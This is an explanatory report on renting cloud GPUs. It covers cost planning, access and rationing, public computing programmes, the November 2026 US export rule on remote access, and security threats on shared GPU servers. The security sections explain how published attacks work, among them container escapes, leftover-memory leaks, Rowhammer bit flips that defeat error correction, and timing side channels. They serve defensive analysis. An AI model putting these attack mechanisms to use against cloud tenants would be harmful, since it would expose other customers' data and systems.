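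Suppose a company always needs four GPUs, and needs ten for eight hours on weekdays. At a rent of $3.92 an hour, owning a GPU is cheaper if it is used for more than 38% of the year, or about 3,300 hours. The company should own the four GPUs it always needs, which each run 8,760 hours a year, and rent the other six, which each run only 2,080.

| Plan | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Rent all ten on demand, when needed | $186,000 |
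| Reserve four at $2.35 an hour, rent six for the peaks | $131,000 |
| Own all ten | $130,000 |
| Own four, rent six for the peaks | $101,000 |

This plan also limits the effect of a price rise. If rents rose by 50%, the company's costs would increase by about 24%, compared with 50% for a company that rented everything on demand. Owning all ten would be cheaper if rents exceeded $6.25 an hour.

Using two sites adds some work and cost because the company has to keep its software running in both places and copy data between them. If the rented GPUs produce 400 gigabytes of results each working day, downloading everything at AWS's rate would cost about $9,400 a year, nearly a third of what the company saves by not owning all ten. The best jobs to send to the cloud are therefore those that use little data or whose results can stay there.

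The company also needs to know its steady load before it buys hardware. Wise notes that many universities start with cloud services to find out how much computing people will use, then invest in their own hardware. A few months of rental bills would show how many GPUs are busy at night and at weekends, a better basis for a five-year purchase than a forecast.

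## Who gains access through GPU rental, and who is still left out?

GPU rental has opened high-performance computing to people who could never have bought the hardware. It has done much less for anyone who needs hundreds of GPUs for months, because the total bill is still large and providers prefer customers who sign long contracts. Since November 2026, US export rules have also limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad.

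### Price, running cost and availability

Renting a GPU avoids the cost of buying one. At the median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour, a student who needs an H100 for 20 hours pays about $78 instead of tens of thousands of dollars.

Customers who rent still pay for running the machine, but only for the hours they use, so rental is cheap for small projects but not for large ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the one-year contract price in March 2026, that would cost about $6.6 million, not including salaries, data and failed experiments.

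When GPUs are scarce, rental providers also decide who gets them, so a customer who can afford the listed price may still be turned down.

### How providers ration their GPUs

New customers usually first face an account quota, a limit on how much an account can run at once. AWS counts its quotas in virtual CPUs, and its published default for its most powerful GPU machines has been zero. A server with eight H100s has 192 virtual CPUs, so a new customer has to request a quota of at least 192 and wait for approval. Quotas protect the provider against stolen credit cards and the customer against accidental bills. An approved quota does not reserve a GPU, so the customer may still find none available.

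Minimum orders shut out small customers more completely. During the shortage of early 2026, some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single servers, according to SemiAnalysis. A research group that needed only eight GPUs could not rent from them at any price. Most large neoclouds also preferred contracts of two or three years. Some providers, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in short rentals, but on-demand GPUs had sold out across the market.

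Customers also had to order further ahead. By spring, they had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Providers could choose which customers to serve and pick start and end dates that suited their schedules.

Large advance payments favour companies with a lot of cash. SemiAnalysis found smaller AI labs and start-ups agreeing to pay more than 20% in advance on contracts of over four years, which had been unusual for contracts that long. For 1,000 GPUs over four years at $2.35 per GPU per hour, 20% comes to about $16 million.

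Providers have reason to prefer large customers, since one big contract can bring in as much revenue as dozens of small ones with less sales work. The biggest AI labs, which already rent whole clusters for four or five years, were also taking shorter contracts for extra capacity, so they were competing with smaller companies. Some customers were subletting parts of their clusters. This gives small users another way to rent GPUs, but the provider may not know who is using them.

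### Who has the computing power?

Private companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A 2025 Epoch AI study of about 500 AI supercomputers found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in its data, up from 40% in 2019. The United States hosted about 75% and China about 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of global capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between the United States and every other country is too wide to be due to sampling.

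Cloud GPUs are also concentrated in few places. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu studied the major cloud companies' data centres in 2025 and found AI accelerators in only a little over 30 countries. That count overstates the gap in access, because a researcher in Kenya can rent a GPU in Germany. But that researcher usually pays a price set in dollars or euros, and depends on a foreign company and its government's export rules.

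Universities have some GPUs, though often not the newest. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in 2024. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth could use H100s. The sample is small, and people short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer.

### Public programmes

Several governments give researchers and small firms GPU time or pay part of the cost. The table shows four programmes as they stood in 2025. Their capacity has probably grown since.

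| Programme | Capacity | Price to the user | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | Time on federally funded supercomputers, plus cloud credits and other help from companies | Free | Researchers and educators based in the United States |
| European AI Factories | 19 sites selected by October 2025, built around public supercomputers | Free for start-ups and smaller firms doing innovation work | European firms and researchers |
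| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 NVIDIA GPUs in Bristol and about 1,000 Intel GPUs in Cambridge | Free | UK researchers and some smaller firms, through competitions |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs | About 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour on average | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |

The Indian programme is a form of GPU-as-a-service. The government negotiates prices with private cloud companies and pays up to 40% of the bill. The average price of 75 cents covers a mixture of GPUs, some much less powerful than an H100, so an H100 may cost more.

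The European programme matches its grants to the size of the job. A beginner can apply for up to 5,000 GPU-hours, and a more experienced firm can use a fast procedure for up to 50,000. Firms that need more can apply through a slower procedure. At $3.92 each, 50,000 GPU-hours would cost $196,000, so the grant is useful to a small company, but it covers less than 2% of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for V3.

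Even the larger public systems are small compared with commercial ones. A 100-megawatt cluster of the kind AI labs rent holds about 48,000 GPUs, almost nine times as many as the Bristol supercomputer, and each GPU is considerably faster than Bristol's. The UK government said in January 2025 that it would expand its public computing programme at least twentyfold by 2030.

These programmes also have to ration their GPUs. In 2025 India promised 4,096 H100s, equivalent to more than a tenth of its programme's GPUs, to one start-up, Sarvam AI, for six months to build an Indian language model. The choice is defensible because building a large model takes many linked GPUs at once, but it left fewer for everyone else. In the United States, the NAIRR pilot had supported more than 400 research teams by autumn 2025. That number shows demand, but it doesn't measure whether the teams got as much computing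 time as they needed.

Public programmes are therefore most useful for research, teaching and early product development. A firm that needs a GPU every day for years, for example to run a digital twin of its factory, will usually have to rent or buy one commercially.

### Renting a chip that a company may not buy

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could largely avoid these restrictions by renting the same chips in another country.

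Export law traditionally applied to goods, software and technology that moved from one place to another. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

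BIS closed part of the gap in November 2023 by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that BIS confirmed this requirement in May 2026. A Chinese company's Malaysian branch therefore needed a licence to receive advanced chips but could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

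Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, built a business on this difference. It built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of also diverting chips into China, which would have been illegal even under the old rules.

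The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if they know the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its parent company is headquartered there. BIS will decide applications case by case.

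A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future chip supplies. A data centre that starts serving them later also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived legally. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Roughly 760 H100s reach the limit, as do about 330 of the faster B200s.

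A typical engineering firm or university group rents far fewer than 760 GPUs, which is enough to train a capable model. If they ran as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, 760 GPUs would finish the V3 training run in about five months. The most advanced AI labs use many times more GPUs.

A provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. That could work for answering users' requests, which separate machines can handle, but not for training one large model, which requires the GPUs to exchange data constantly.

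The table gives the position in December 2026 for a company with its headquarters in China.

| What the company wants to do | US position |
|---|---|
| Buy advanced chips for use in China | Banned for the most advanced chips; case-by-case licences for certain others |
| Buy advanced chips for its own data centre in another country | Licence required |
| Rent from a data centre outside the United States, above the limit | Supplier or data centre needs a licence |
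| Rent from such a data centre, below the limit | No licence required under the new rule |
| Rent only to run a commercial recommender system | Exempt from the new rule |

The rule also affects customers with no connection to China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach unauthorised users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

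The details may change, because this is an interim rule and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this "unprecedented" and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule.

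### Checking who the customer is

A limit based on the customer's nationality works only if the provider knows who the customer is. Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, but cloud companies have often needed little more than an email address and a payment card.

The new rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. US export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a provider can't protect itself by choosing not to ask. Subletting makes this harder, because the company that signed the contract may not be the one using the GPUs.

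Some Chinese chip buyers have to make similar checks. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the US government's presumption against selling certain chips to China with a case-by-case review. One condition is that the buyer must screen its users and prevent unauthorised remote access.

Other proposals concern the cloud companies themselves. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train certain large AI models. It had not completed that rule by mid-2025. The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

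A separate bill from Representative Michael Lawler would extend US export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If it became law, a future administration could not simply return to the 2009 position.

### Security against lost access

A company that trains a model on a rented GPU gets the same model as one that owns the GPU, so a ban on GPU sales achieves little if rental is unlimited. BIS argues that foreign militaries and intelligence services could use models trained this way for cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development.

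However, rental controls don't address smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. If they were all recent GPUs drawing about two kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and cooling, that would be more than 750,000 GPUs. The estimate may be too high, but even a tenth of that number would be far above the new rental limit.

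Rental is easier to control than sale in one respect, because a provider can switch off a rented GPU within minutes of discovering misuse, while a government cannot recall a chip that has left the country. This is a good argument for allowing some rentals with strict identity checks. Companies that can no longer rent abroad may also try harder to obtain smuggled chips or switch to Chinese ones, and the United States would then know less about what they were doing.

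The checks can reduce customers' privacy. A provider can learn from documents who owns a company, but not whether the company is running a recommender system or training a language model. To apply that exemption, the provider may have to rely on the customer's word or monitor the work. Monitoring would worry any customer with secret designs or personal data, and it conflicts with the technical protections some providers offer to hide customers' data from the provider's staff.

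Providers also face legal uncertainty. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal as "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice could now face questions about business they had thought was lawful.

The early commercial effect appears to be large. In about the first two weeks, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The final loss should be smaller, because some of that business may return once providers get licences and some of the GPUs will go to other customers.

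Universities and local cloud companies in the five additional countries have the strongest complaint. A Malaysian neocloud now needs a licence for new advanced GPUs even if all its customers are Malaysian, while a US hyperscaler can bring the same GPUs into the country without one. If licences are slow, Malaysian firms will have fewer local providers and may have to rent from hyperscalers, which in September 2026 charged about three times as much for H100s as specialist clouds did.

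## How can one customer's data leak or be altered on shared GPU infrastructure?

Customers who rent GPUs have to copy their data onto machines that other customers may also be using. The most serious known threat from other customers is a flaw in the software that connects containers to GPUs, because it can give one customer control of a whole server. Researchers have also changed data in GPU memory and worked out what another user was running, though usually in conditions that favoured the attacker. None of the papers and advisories discussed below reports a criminal using these methods against a real customer.

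### What needs protection, and from whom

A pump manufacturer that runs a digital twin on rented GPUs has to protect its input data, such as design drawings and sensor readings. It also has to protect the AI model it trained to predict breakdowns, and the results, such as the recommended speed for each pump. A competitor who copied the drawings or the model would save years of work. Altered results could do more harm, because the manufacturer might run a pump too fast without knowing it.

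Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a GPU normally has to hold data in readable form while working on it.

The attacker may be another tenant, since anyone can rent space on the same hardware. An outsider without an account has to get malicious software onto the server another way, for example by hiding it in a container that a customer downloads. Attackers also steal passwords, and a provider could be dishonest, but better separation between tenants solves neither problem.

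### Containers that could take over their host

In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in its Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use a server's GPUs. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

A container cannot normally reach the host's GPU driver, so whenever a container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program on the host with administrator rights. According to *NVIDIAScape*, an analysis by Wiz, the cloud security company that found the flaw, the helper accepted some of its settings from the container. Whoever built the container could use those settings to make the helper run their own code and take control of the host.

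An attacker in that position can read or change the data and models of every customer whose containers run on the server. The risk was greatest at AI services that let customers run their own containers on shared machines. But an attacker could also trick an employee into running a malicious container on a server that wasn't reachable from the internet, so companies that owned their GPUs had to fix the flaw too.

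Wiz demonstrated the attack at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025 and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, a related package for Kubernetes. Administrators who couldn't update at once could turn off the faulty helper. In its advisory *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), the European research-computing body EGI gave its sites one week to update, apply a workaround or remove the software.

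Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News. That figure is a poor measure of how many customers a stranger could have attacked, because many companies run only their own containers. An attacker would first have had to get them to run a malicious one.

There is no public sign that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack, but the evidence is thin. According to the flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation on 18 July 2025, only a day after the details became public. A statistical forecast in the same entry, from October 2026, put the chance of an attempt in the following 30 days at about 3.3%, which is low but higher than for about 88% of the flaws the forecast covers.

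The toolkit has had several similar problems. In 2024 Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, also rated 9.0, which allowed a container to take over its host. In 2025 it described a way to bypass the protection against that flaw. NVIDIA's July 2025 update fixed a second flaw in the same versions, rated 8.5, which Wiz's *CVE-2025-23267* traces to another of the toolkit's helpers. A provider that relies on containers alone should therefore expect more flaws of this kind.

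Wiz says its researchers used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data on two working cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. This is the best evidence that such flaws matter outside a contest.

Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer, which NVIDIA also recommends. An attacker who escaped from a container would then need a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach other customers.

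### Data left in GPU memory

A GPU may not erase its memory when a program has finished with it. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that on some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one program could read data that another had left in local memory, a small, fast store that a group of cores uses as scratch space.

The tested GPU, an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, has 84 groups of cores with 64 kilobytes of local memory each. One reading recovered all of this memory, about 5.5 megabytes. Repeated readings while another user's chatbot answered a single question recovered 181 megabytes in total, enough to reconstruct the answer with few errors. The leaked data included the numbers going into the AI model's last layer. To turn them back into words, the attacker needed a copy of the same model to repeat that layer's calculation.

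NVIDIA said its GPUs were not affected, possibly because researchers had already found memory leaks in them. By February 2024, Qualcomm and Imagination, another GPU designer, had released fixes, Apple had fixed some devices, and AMD was still working on the problem.

Erasing GPU memory only at the end of a rental would not have stopped this leak, because both programs were using the GPU during the same period. Instead, a program would have to clear its local memory after every small routine. Few customers could make that change themselves, since most of the routines are in libraries that someone else wrote.

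### Changing data without permission to write it

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the memory has to restore it regularly, about 43 times a second on NVIDIA's RTX A6000. Reading one row of memory over and over makes the neighbouring rows lose charge faster. If a charge changes enough before the memory restores it, the bit can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to access. Memory chips contain a defence that restores the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but it can track only a limited number of rows.

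Security researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, the A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also rent out. The researchers tested four sections of memory for 30 hours each and found only eight bits that would flip.

Flipping a single bit in ResNet50, an image-recognition model, cut its accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Each of the model's weights is stored in 16 bits, five of which form an exponent that sets how large the number is. Changing the most important exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the rest of the calculation. Two of the four flips the researchers tried hit this bit. The other two hit less important bits and changed accuracy by less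 than a tenth of a percentage point.

The same group at the University of Toronto then used bit flips to access other programs' data. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. By corrupting an entry in its own table, a program could read and change everything in the GPU's memory. The researchers copied secret encryption keys and the weights of a language model. They also took control of the host, even though the IOMMU limited which parts of main memory the GPU could reach.

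Both attacks worked only with the GPU's error correction switched off. When it is on, the A6000 appears to store one byte of check data for each 16-byte block. This lets it repair one wrong bit per block and detect two, but three wrong bits may pass as correct. Many users leave error correction off because it slows the GPU and takes up memory. The Toronto group found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 or A4000 GPUs with it off by default. In 2025, NVIDIA advised turning it on.

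That advice stopped being sufficient in 2026. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more intensive form of the attack on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With error correction off, they produced about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first study.

The increase matters because the number of blocks with two wrong bits grows with the square of the number of flips. If n flips land at random among W blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is roughly:

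n² ÷ (2 × W)

On the A5000, the researchers found about 94,400 flips in four sections of memory, which contain about 16.8 million blocks. The formula gives about 265 double flips for those numbers, and the researchers found 306. For the eight flips in the first study, it gives about a one-in-a-million chance of a double flip. Error correction therefore stopped the early attacks only while flips were rare, and that protection disappears when flips become common.

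With error correction on, the new attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. If the provider needs 18 minutes to restart the server each time, customers lose about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the GPU had recorded enough errors to count as defective under NVIDIA's replacement rules. A malicious customer could therefore make the provider lose both time and money.

Lin and colleagues also took control of the host with error correction on. Preparing the attack took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. One triple bit flip let them do this even with the IOMMU on. Double bit flips worked only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU stopped the attacking program within about 10 milliseconds of detecting the error.

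Most of the GPUs that AI companies rent use different memory, and there is no published evidence that these attacks work on them. The first study found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on the A10, L4, L40, A30 or RTX 4090. Those results are encouraging but do not prove the GPUs are safe, since the A6000 looked almost safe in 2025. Neither list includes the H100 or B200, which have extra error correction inside the memory chips. That correction should make an attack harder but could still fail if several bits flip together.

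NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. According to OSG (2026), a research-computing network, NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but together with the IOMMU and monitoring for unusual memory errors. NVIDIA also advises customers who need more security to use data-centre GPUs. A driver update alone cannot fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, which makes it more urgent for providers to act.

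### Working out what a neighbour is doing

A program can gather information about other programs on the same machine without reading their data. When two programs compete for the same part of the machine, they slow each other down, and either one can measure its own delays. Security researchers call this source of information a side channel.

MIG slices have their own memory and cache but share some parts of the GPU. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a leak between slices of NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each area of the CPU's memory, then moves the most-used data closer to the GPU. All slices share one set of counters and one driver, so a busy program in one slice affects when data moves in another.

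A program watching for these changes could identify with 94% accuracy which of ten test programs was running in a neighbouring slice. It could also estimate how much text a language model was processing, with an average error of about five tokens (words or parts of words).

NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leaked information was coarse and tenants who don't trust each other do not share NVLink connections. Nazaraliyev and colleagues correctly answer that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection, and the leak shows that MIG separates tenants less completely than its description suggests. But NVIDIA is right that the information is coarse, since an attacker can learn what kind of job a neighbour is running and roughly how large it is, but not its contents.

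The leak is more dangerous if the attacker has already hidden a program in the victim's software. That program can send data by creating a pattern of delays, even without a network connection. On the GH200, such a channel carried about 8,500 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds to send, but a 16-gigabyte AI model would take nearly six months.

A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't share its components with other customers, but two GPUs in one server may still use the same main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a program on one GPU that repeatedly timed its own reads from main memory. The reads took longer while a language model on another GPU was writing to that memory. The researchers could use the length of each slow period to rank the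 model's answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. They could also tell whether the model had refused a request with up to 95.5% accuracy, provided its refusals were shorter than its normal answers.

The method works only if the model keeps some of its data in main memory and writes to it steadily. A commercial-style set-up that wrote in short bursts showed no measurable leak. Even in favourable conditions, the full attack failed on about a third of new runs. Providers can nearly eliminate the leak by giving tenants GPUs that use different memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to main memory. In a server with two CPUs, this may only require giving each tenant GPUs attached to a different CPU.

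The direct links between GPUs can also leak information. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, tested eight-GPU V100 machines on Google Cloud and found that a customer in one virtual machine could see how much traffic passed over links connected to another customer's GPUs. The traffic was different for each 3D scene, so the researchers could identify which cartoon character the other virtual machine was drawing, with a score above 88% on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications.

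This attack depended on traffic counters that newer NVIDIA drivers can hide from ordinary users. But cloud customers could install an older driver, so the provider would have to block the counters some other way. The researchers left newer versions of NVLink for future work, so customers renting H100s can't tell from this study whether the leak remains.

### How realistic are the attacks?

The table compares the tests with an ordinary cloud rental.

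| Attack | Where researchers tested it | What helped the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Container escape | A hacking contest, with similar flaws shown on live services | Customers' containers on one host, without virtual machines between them |
| LeftoverLocals | An AMD gaming GPU | Two users' programs on one GPU |
| GPUHammer | A workstation with an A6000 | Shared GPU memory and no error correction |
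| GPUThor | Rented A4000, A4500 and A5000 GPUs, and the researchers' own A6000 | Days of preparation on the same GPU |
| PAGE404 | GH200s at Lambda, a cloud company, and CloudLab, a research network | Tenants in containers with one shared driver |
| Shared main memory | The researchers' machines and a rented server | A neighbour that wrote to main memory steadily |
| NVBleed | V100s on Google Cloud | An older driver |

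The container escape is the most worrying because it needed the fewest special conditions and gave the attacker the most. Wiz called it "incredibly" easy to exploit. A side-channel attacker has to share a server with the right victim and know roughly what to look for, and then learns only a hint about the victim's work. Getting onto the same server as a chosen victim is difficult in a large cloud, although Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier research showing it can be done.

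The security company Trend Micro reached a similar ranking. In *Navigating the Threat Landscape for Cloud-Based GPUs*, Huq, Lin and colleagues rated denial-of-service attacks and cryptocurrency-mining malware as highly likely, and side channels and spying between virtual machines as moderately likely. These are expert judgements, and the article does not give the number of incidents behind them.

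Attackers who mine cryptocurrency want the GPU itself and may have no interest in the customer's data, but they can still run up a significant bill. Using eight H100s over a weekend would cost about $1,500 at $3.92 per GPU-hour.

The lack of recorded incidents is reassuring mainly for attacks that customers would notice, such as those that keep crashing a GPU or double a bill. Customers would probably not notice a neighbour timing its own memory reads, and Sorensen and Khlaaf warn that there are very few ways to detect someone reading leftover data. Most customers can still reasonably treat side channels as a low risk, because these attacks take considerable effort and reveal little information.

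### What protection costs

Patching is the cheapest defence and should come first. It takes some staff time and a short interruption, and it fixes flaws that attackers can already read about. Customers can't patch a provider's servers themselves, but they can ask how quickly the provider installed version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. In July 2025, a good answer would have been within a few days.

| Defence | Cost | What it protects against | What remains |
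|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Staff time and short interruptions | Known software flaws | Unknown flaws and hardware weaknesses |
| A separate virtual machine for each customer | A little speed and more administration | Containers that escape | Hypervisor flaws and most side channels |
| Clearing memory | Little between rentals, more after every routine | Leftover data | Attacks on data in use |
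| Error correction | 3–10% slower and about 6.5% less memory on an A6000 | Single bit flips | Several flips in one block |
| Renting a whole GPU | Paying for any part of the GPU that is idle | Leaks and bit flips between tenants on one GPU | Shared main memory and links |
| Renting a whole server | Paying for any GPUs that are idle | Nearly every attack here by another tenant | Malicious downloads and shared networks or storage |

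Virtual machines are good value because they slow the GPU only slightly and limit the damage from container flaws that nobody has found yet.

Error correction is worth having on a shared GPU, even though it uses about 3 of an A6000's 48 gigabytes of memory and could make a ten-hour job take about eleven hours. It stops the simpler attacks and repairs accidental errors that could otherwise spoil a long simulation. The provider can also treat repeated corrections as a sign that an attack is under way, although Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

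When one tenant rents a whole GPU, its memory holds no other tenant's data to steal or alter. If that GPU also belongs to a single virtual machine, a tenant who uses bit flips to attack the driver should gain control only of their own machine. The provider still has to check the GPU's firmware and memory before renting it to someone else. When tenants share a GPU, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) should also prevent bit flips from spreading between them, because each slice uses separate memory channels.

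Renting a whole server gives the strongest protection but can be expensive for a small job. At $3.92 per GPU-hour, one H100 costs about $157 for a 40-hour week, while a server with eight costs about $1,254. A customer who can keep all eight busy pays nothing extra for the separation. For most engineering firms that need only one GPU, a whole GPU in their own virtual machine is probably enough. The extra $1,100 a week is easier to justify if a determined competitor would value the firm's designs, especially if the firm needs the server for only a few weeks.

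## Can data be kept secret from the cloud provider itself?

Customers can now use confidential computing to hide data from most of a cloud provider's staff and software, even while a GPU is processing it. This slows the GPU by about 1% to 18% when the software is well configured. The protection is much weaker against a provider willing to tamper with its own servers. In 2025, researchers used a device that cost less than $1,000 to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one.

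### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Encryption protects a pump manufacturer's drawings during the upload and on the provider's disks, but an ordinary program cannot calculate with encrypted data. To multiply a pressure by an area, for example, a simulation must first decrypt both numbers. Until the program encrypts the results, the data is readable in the server's memory, on the connection to the GPU and in the GPU's own memory.

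The provider runs the hypervisor, which can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on the server. A dishonest administrator, a hacker with the administrator's password, or another tenant who had taken over the host could therefore copy the drawings. Someone inside the data centre could also attach a probe to the wiring.

With confidential computing, a program decrypts data only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor and its memory that the provider's software cannot access.

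### A confidential job, step by step

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how a protected GPU job runs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced much of the same process on an H100. It goes roughly as follows:

1. **Start the GPU.** The provider switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU will run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
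2. **Start the virtual machine.** The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor does not have. Intel calls its version of this feature TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
3. **Agree on keys.** The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU exchange messages that let both calculate the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out. On an H100, they derive 44 separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
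4. **Attest.** The GPU produces a signed report on its firmware and settings, and the CPU produces one on the virtual machine. The customer's software, or a service it trusts, checks both.
5. **Release the customer's keys.** If the reports are correct, the customer sends the virtual machine the keys that decrypt the drawings or the AI model.
6. **Send the data to the GPU.** The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the data again and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU copies the data from there, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it in its own protected memory.
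7. **Return the results.** The GPU encrypts the results and sends them back through a bounce buffer. At the end of the job, it deletes the keys and wipes its memory.

The provider can read the bounce buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. A counter changes the encryption for every message, so the same drawing looks different each time it is sent. The counter also stops an attacker from successfully resending a recorded message, because the receiver accepts only the next number.

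Attestation depends on a secret that NVIDIA builds into each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU uses it to create the key that signs the attestation report, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. The report has room for 64 measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of the firmware and settings. The verifying software compares them with the values NVIDIA has published for that version and checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation normally happens once, at the start, so it does not delay later requests.

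Customers can usually run their existing programs unchanged, but they have to rent at least one whole GPU because confidential mode does not currently work with the slices that Multi-Instance GPU creates. This rules out some of the cheapest ways to rent.

### What Blackwell adds to Hopper

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In confidential mode, an H100 encrypts its traffic to and from the CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory or its NVLink connections to other GPUs.

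For a customer who needs several GPUs, the unencrypted memory is probably a smaller weakness than the NVLink connections. A hardware firewall keeps the provider's software out of the memory. The memory is also in the same package as the processor, so anyone who opened the package to probe it would risk destroying the chip. One virtual machine can use all eight GPUs in a Hopper server, but somebody with access to the NVLink switches between them might be able to read their traffic.

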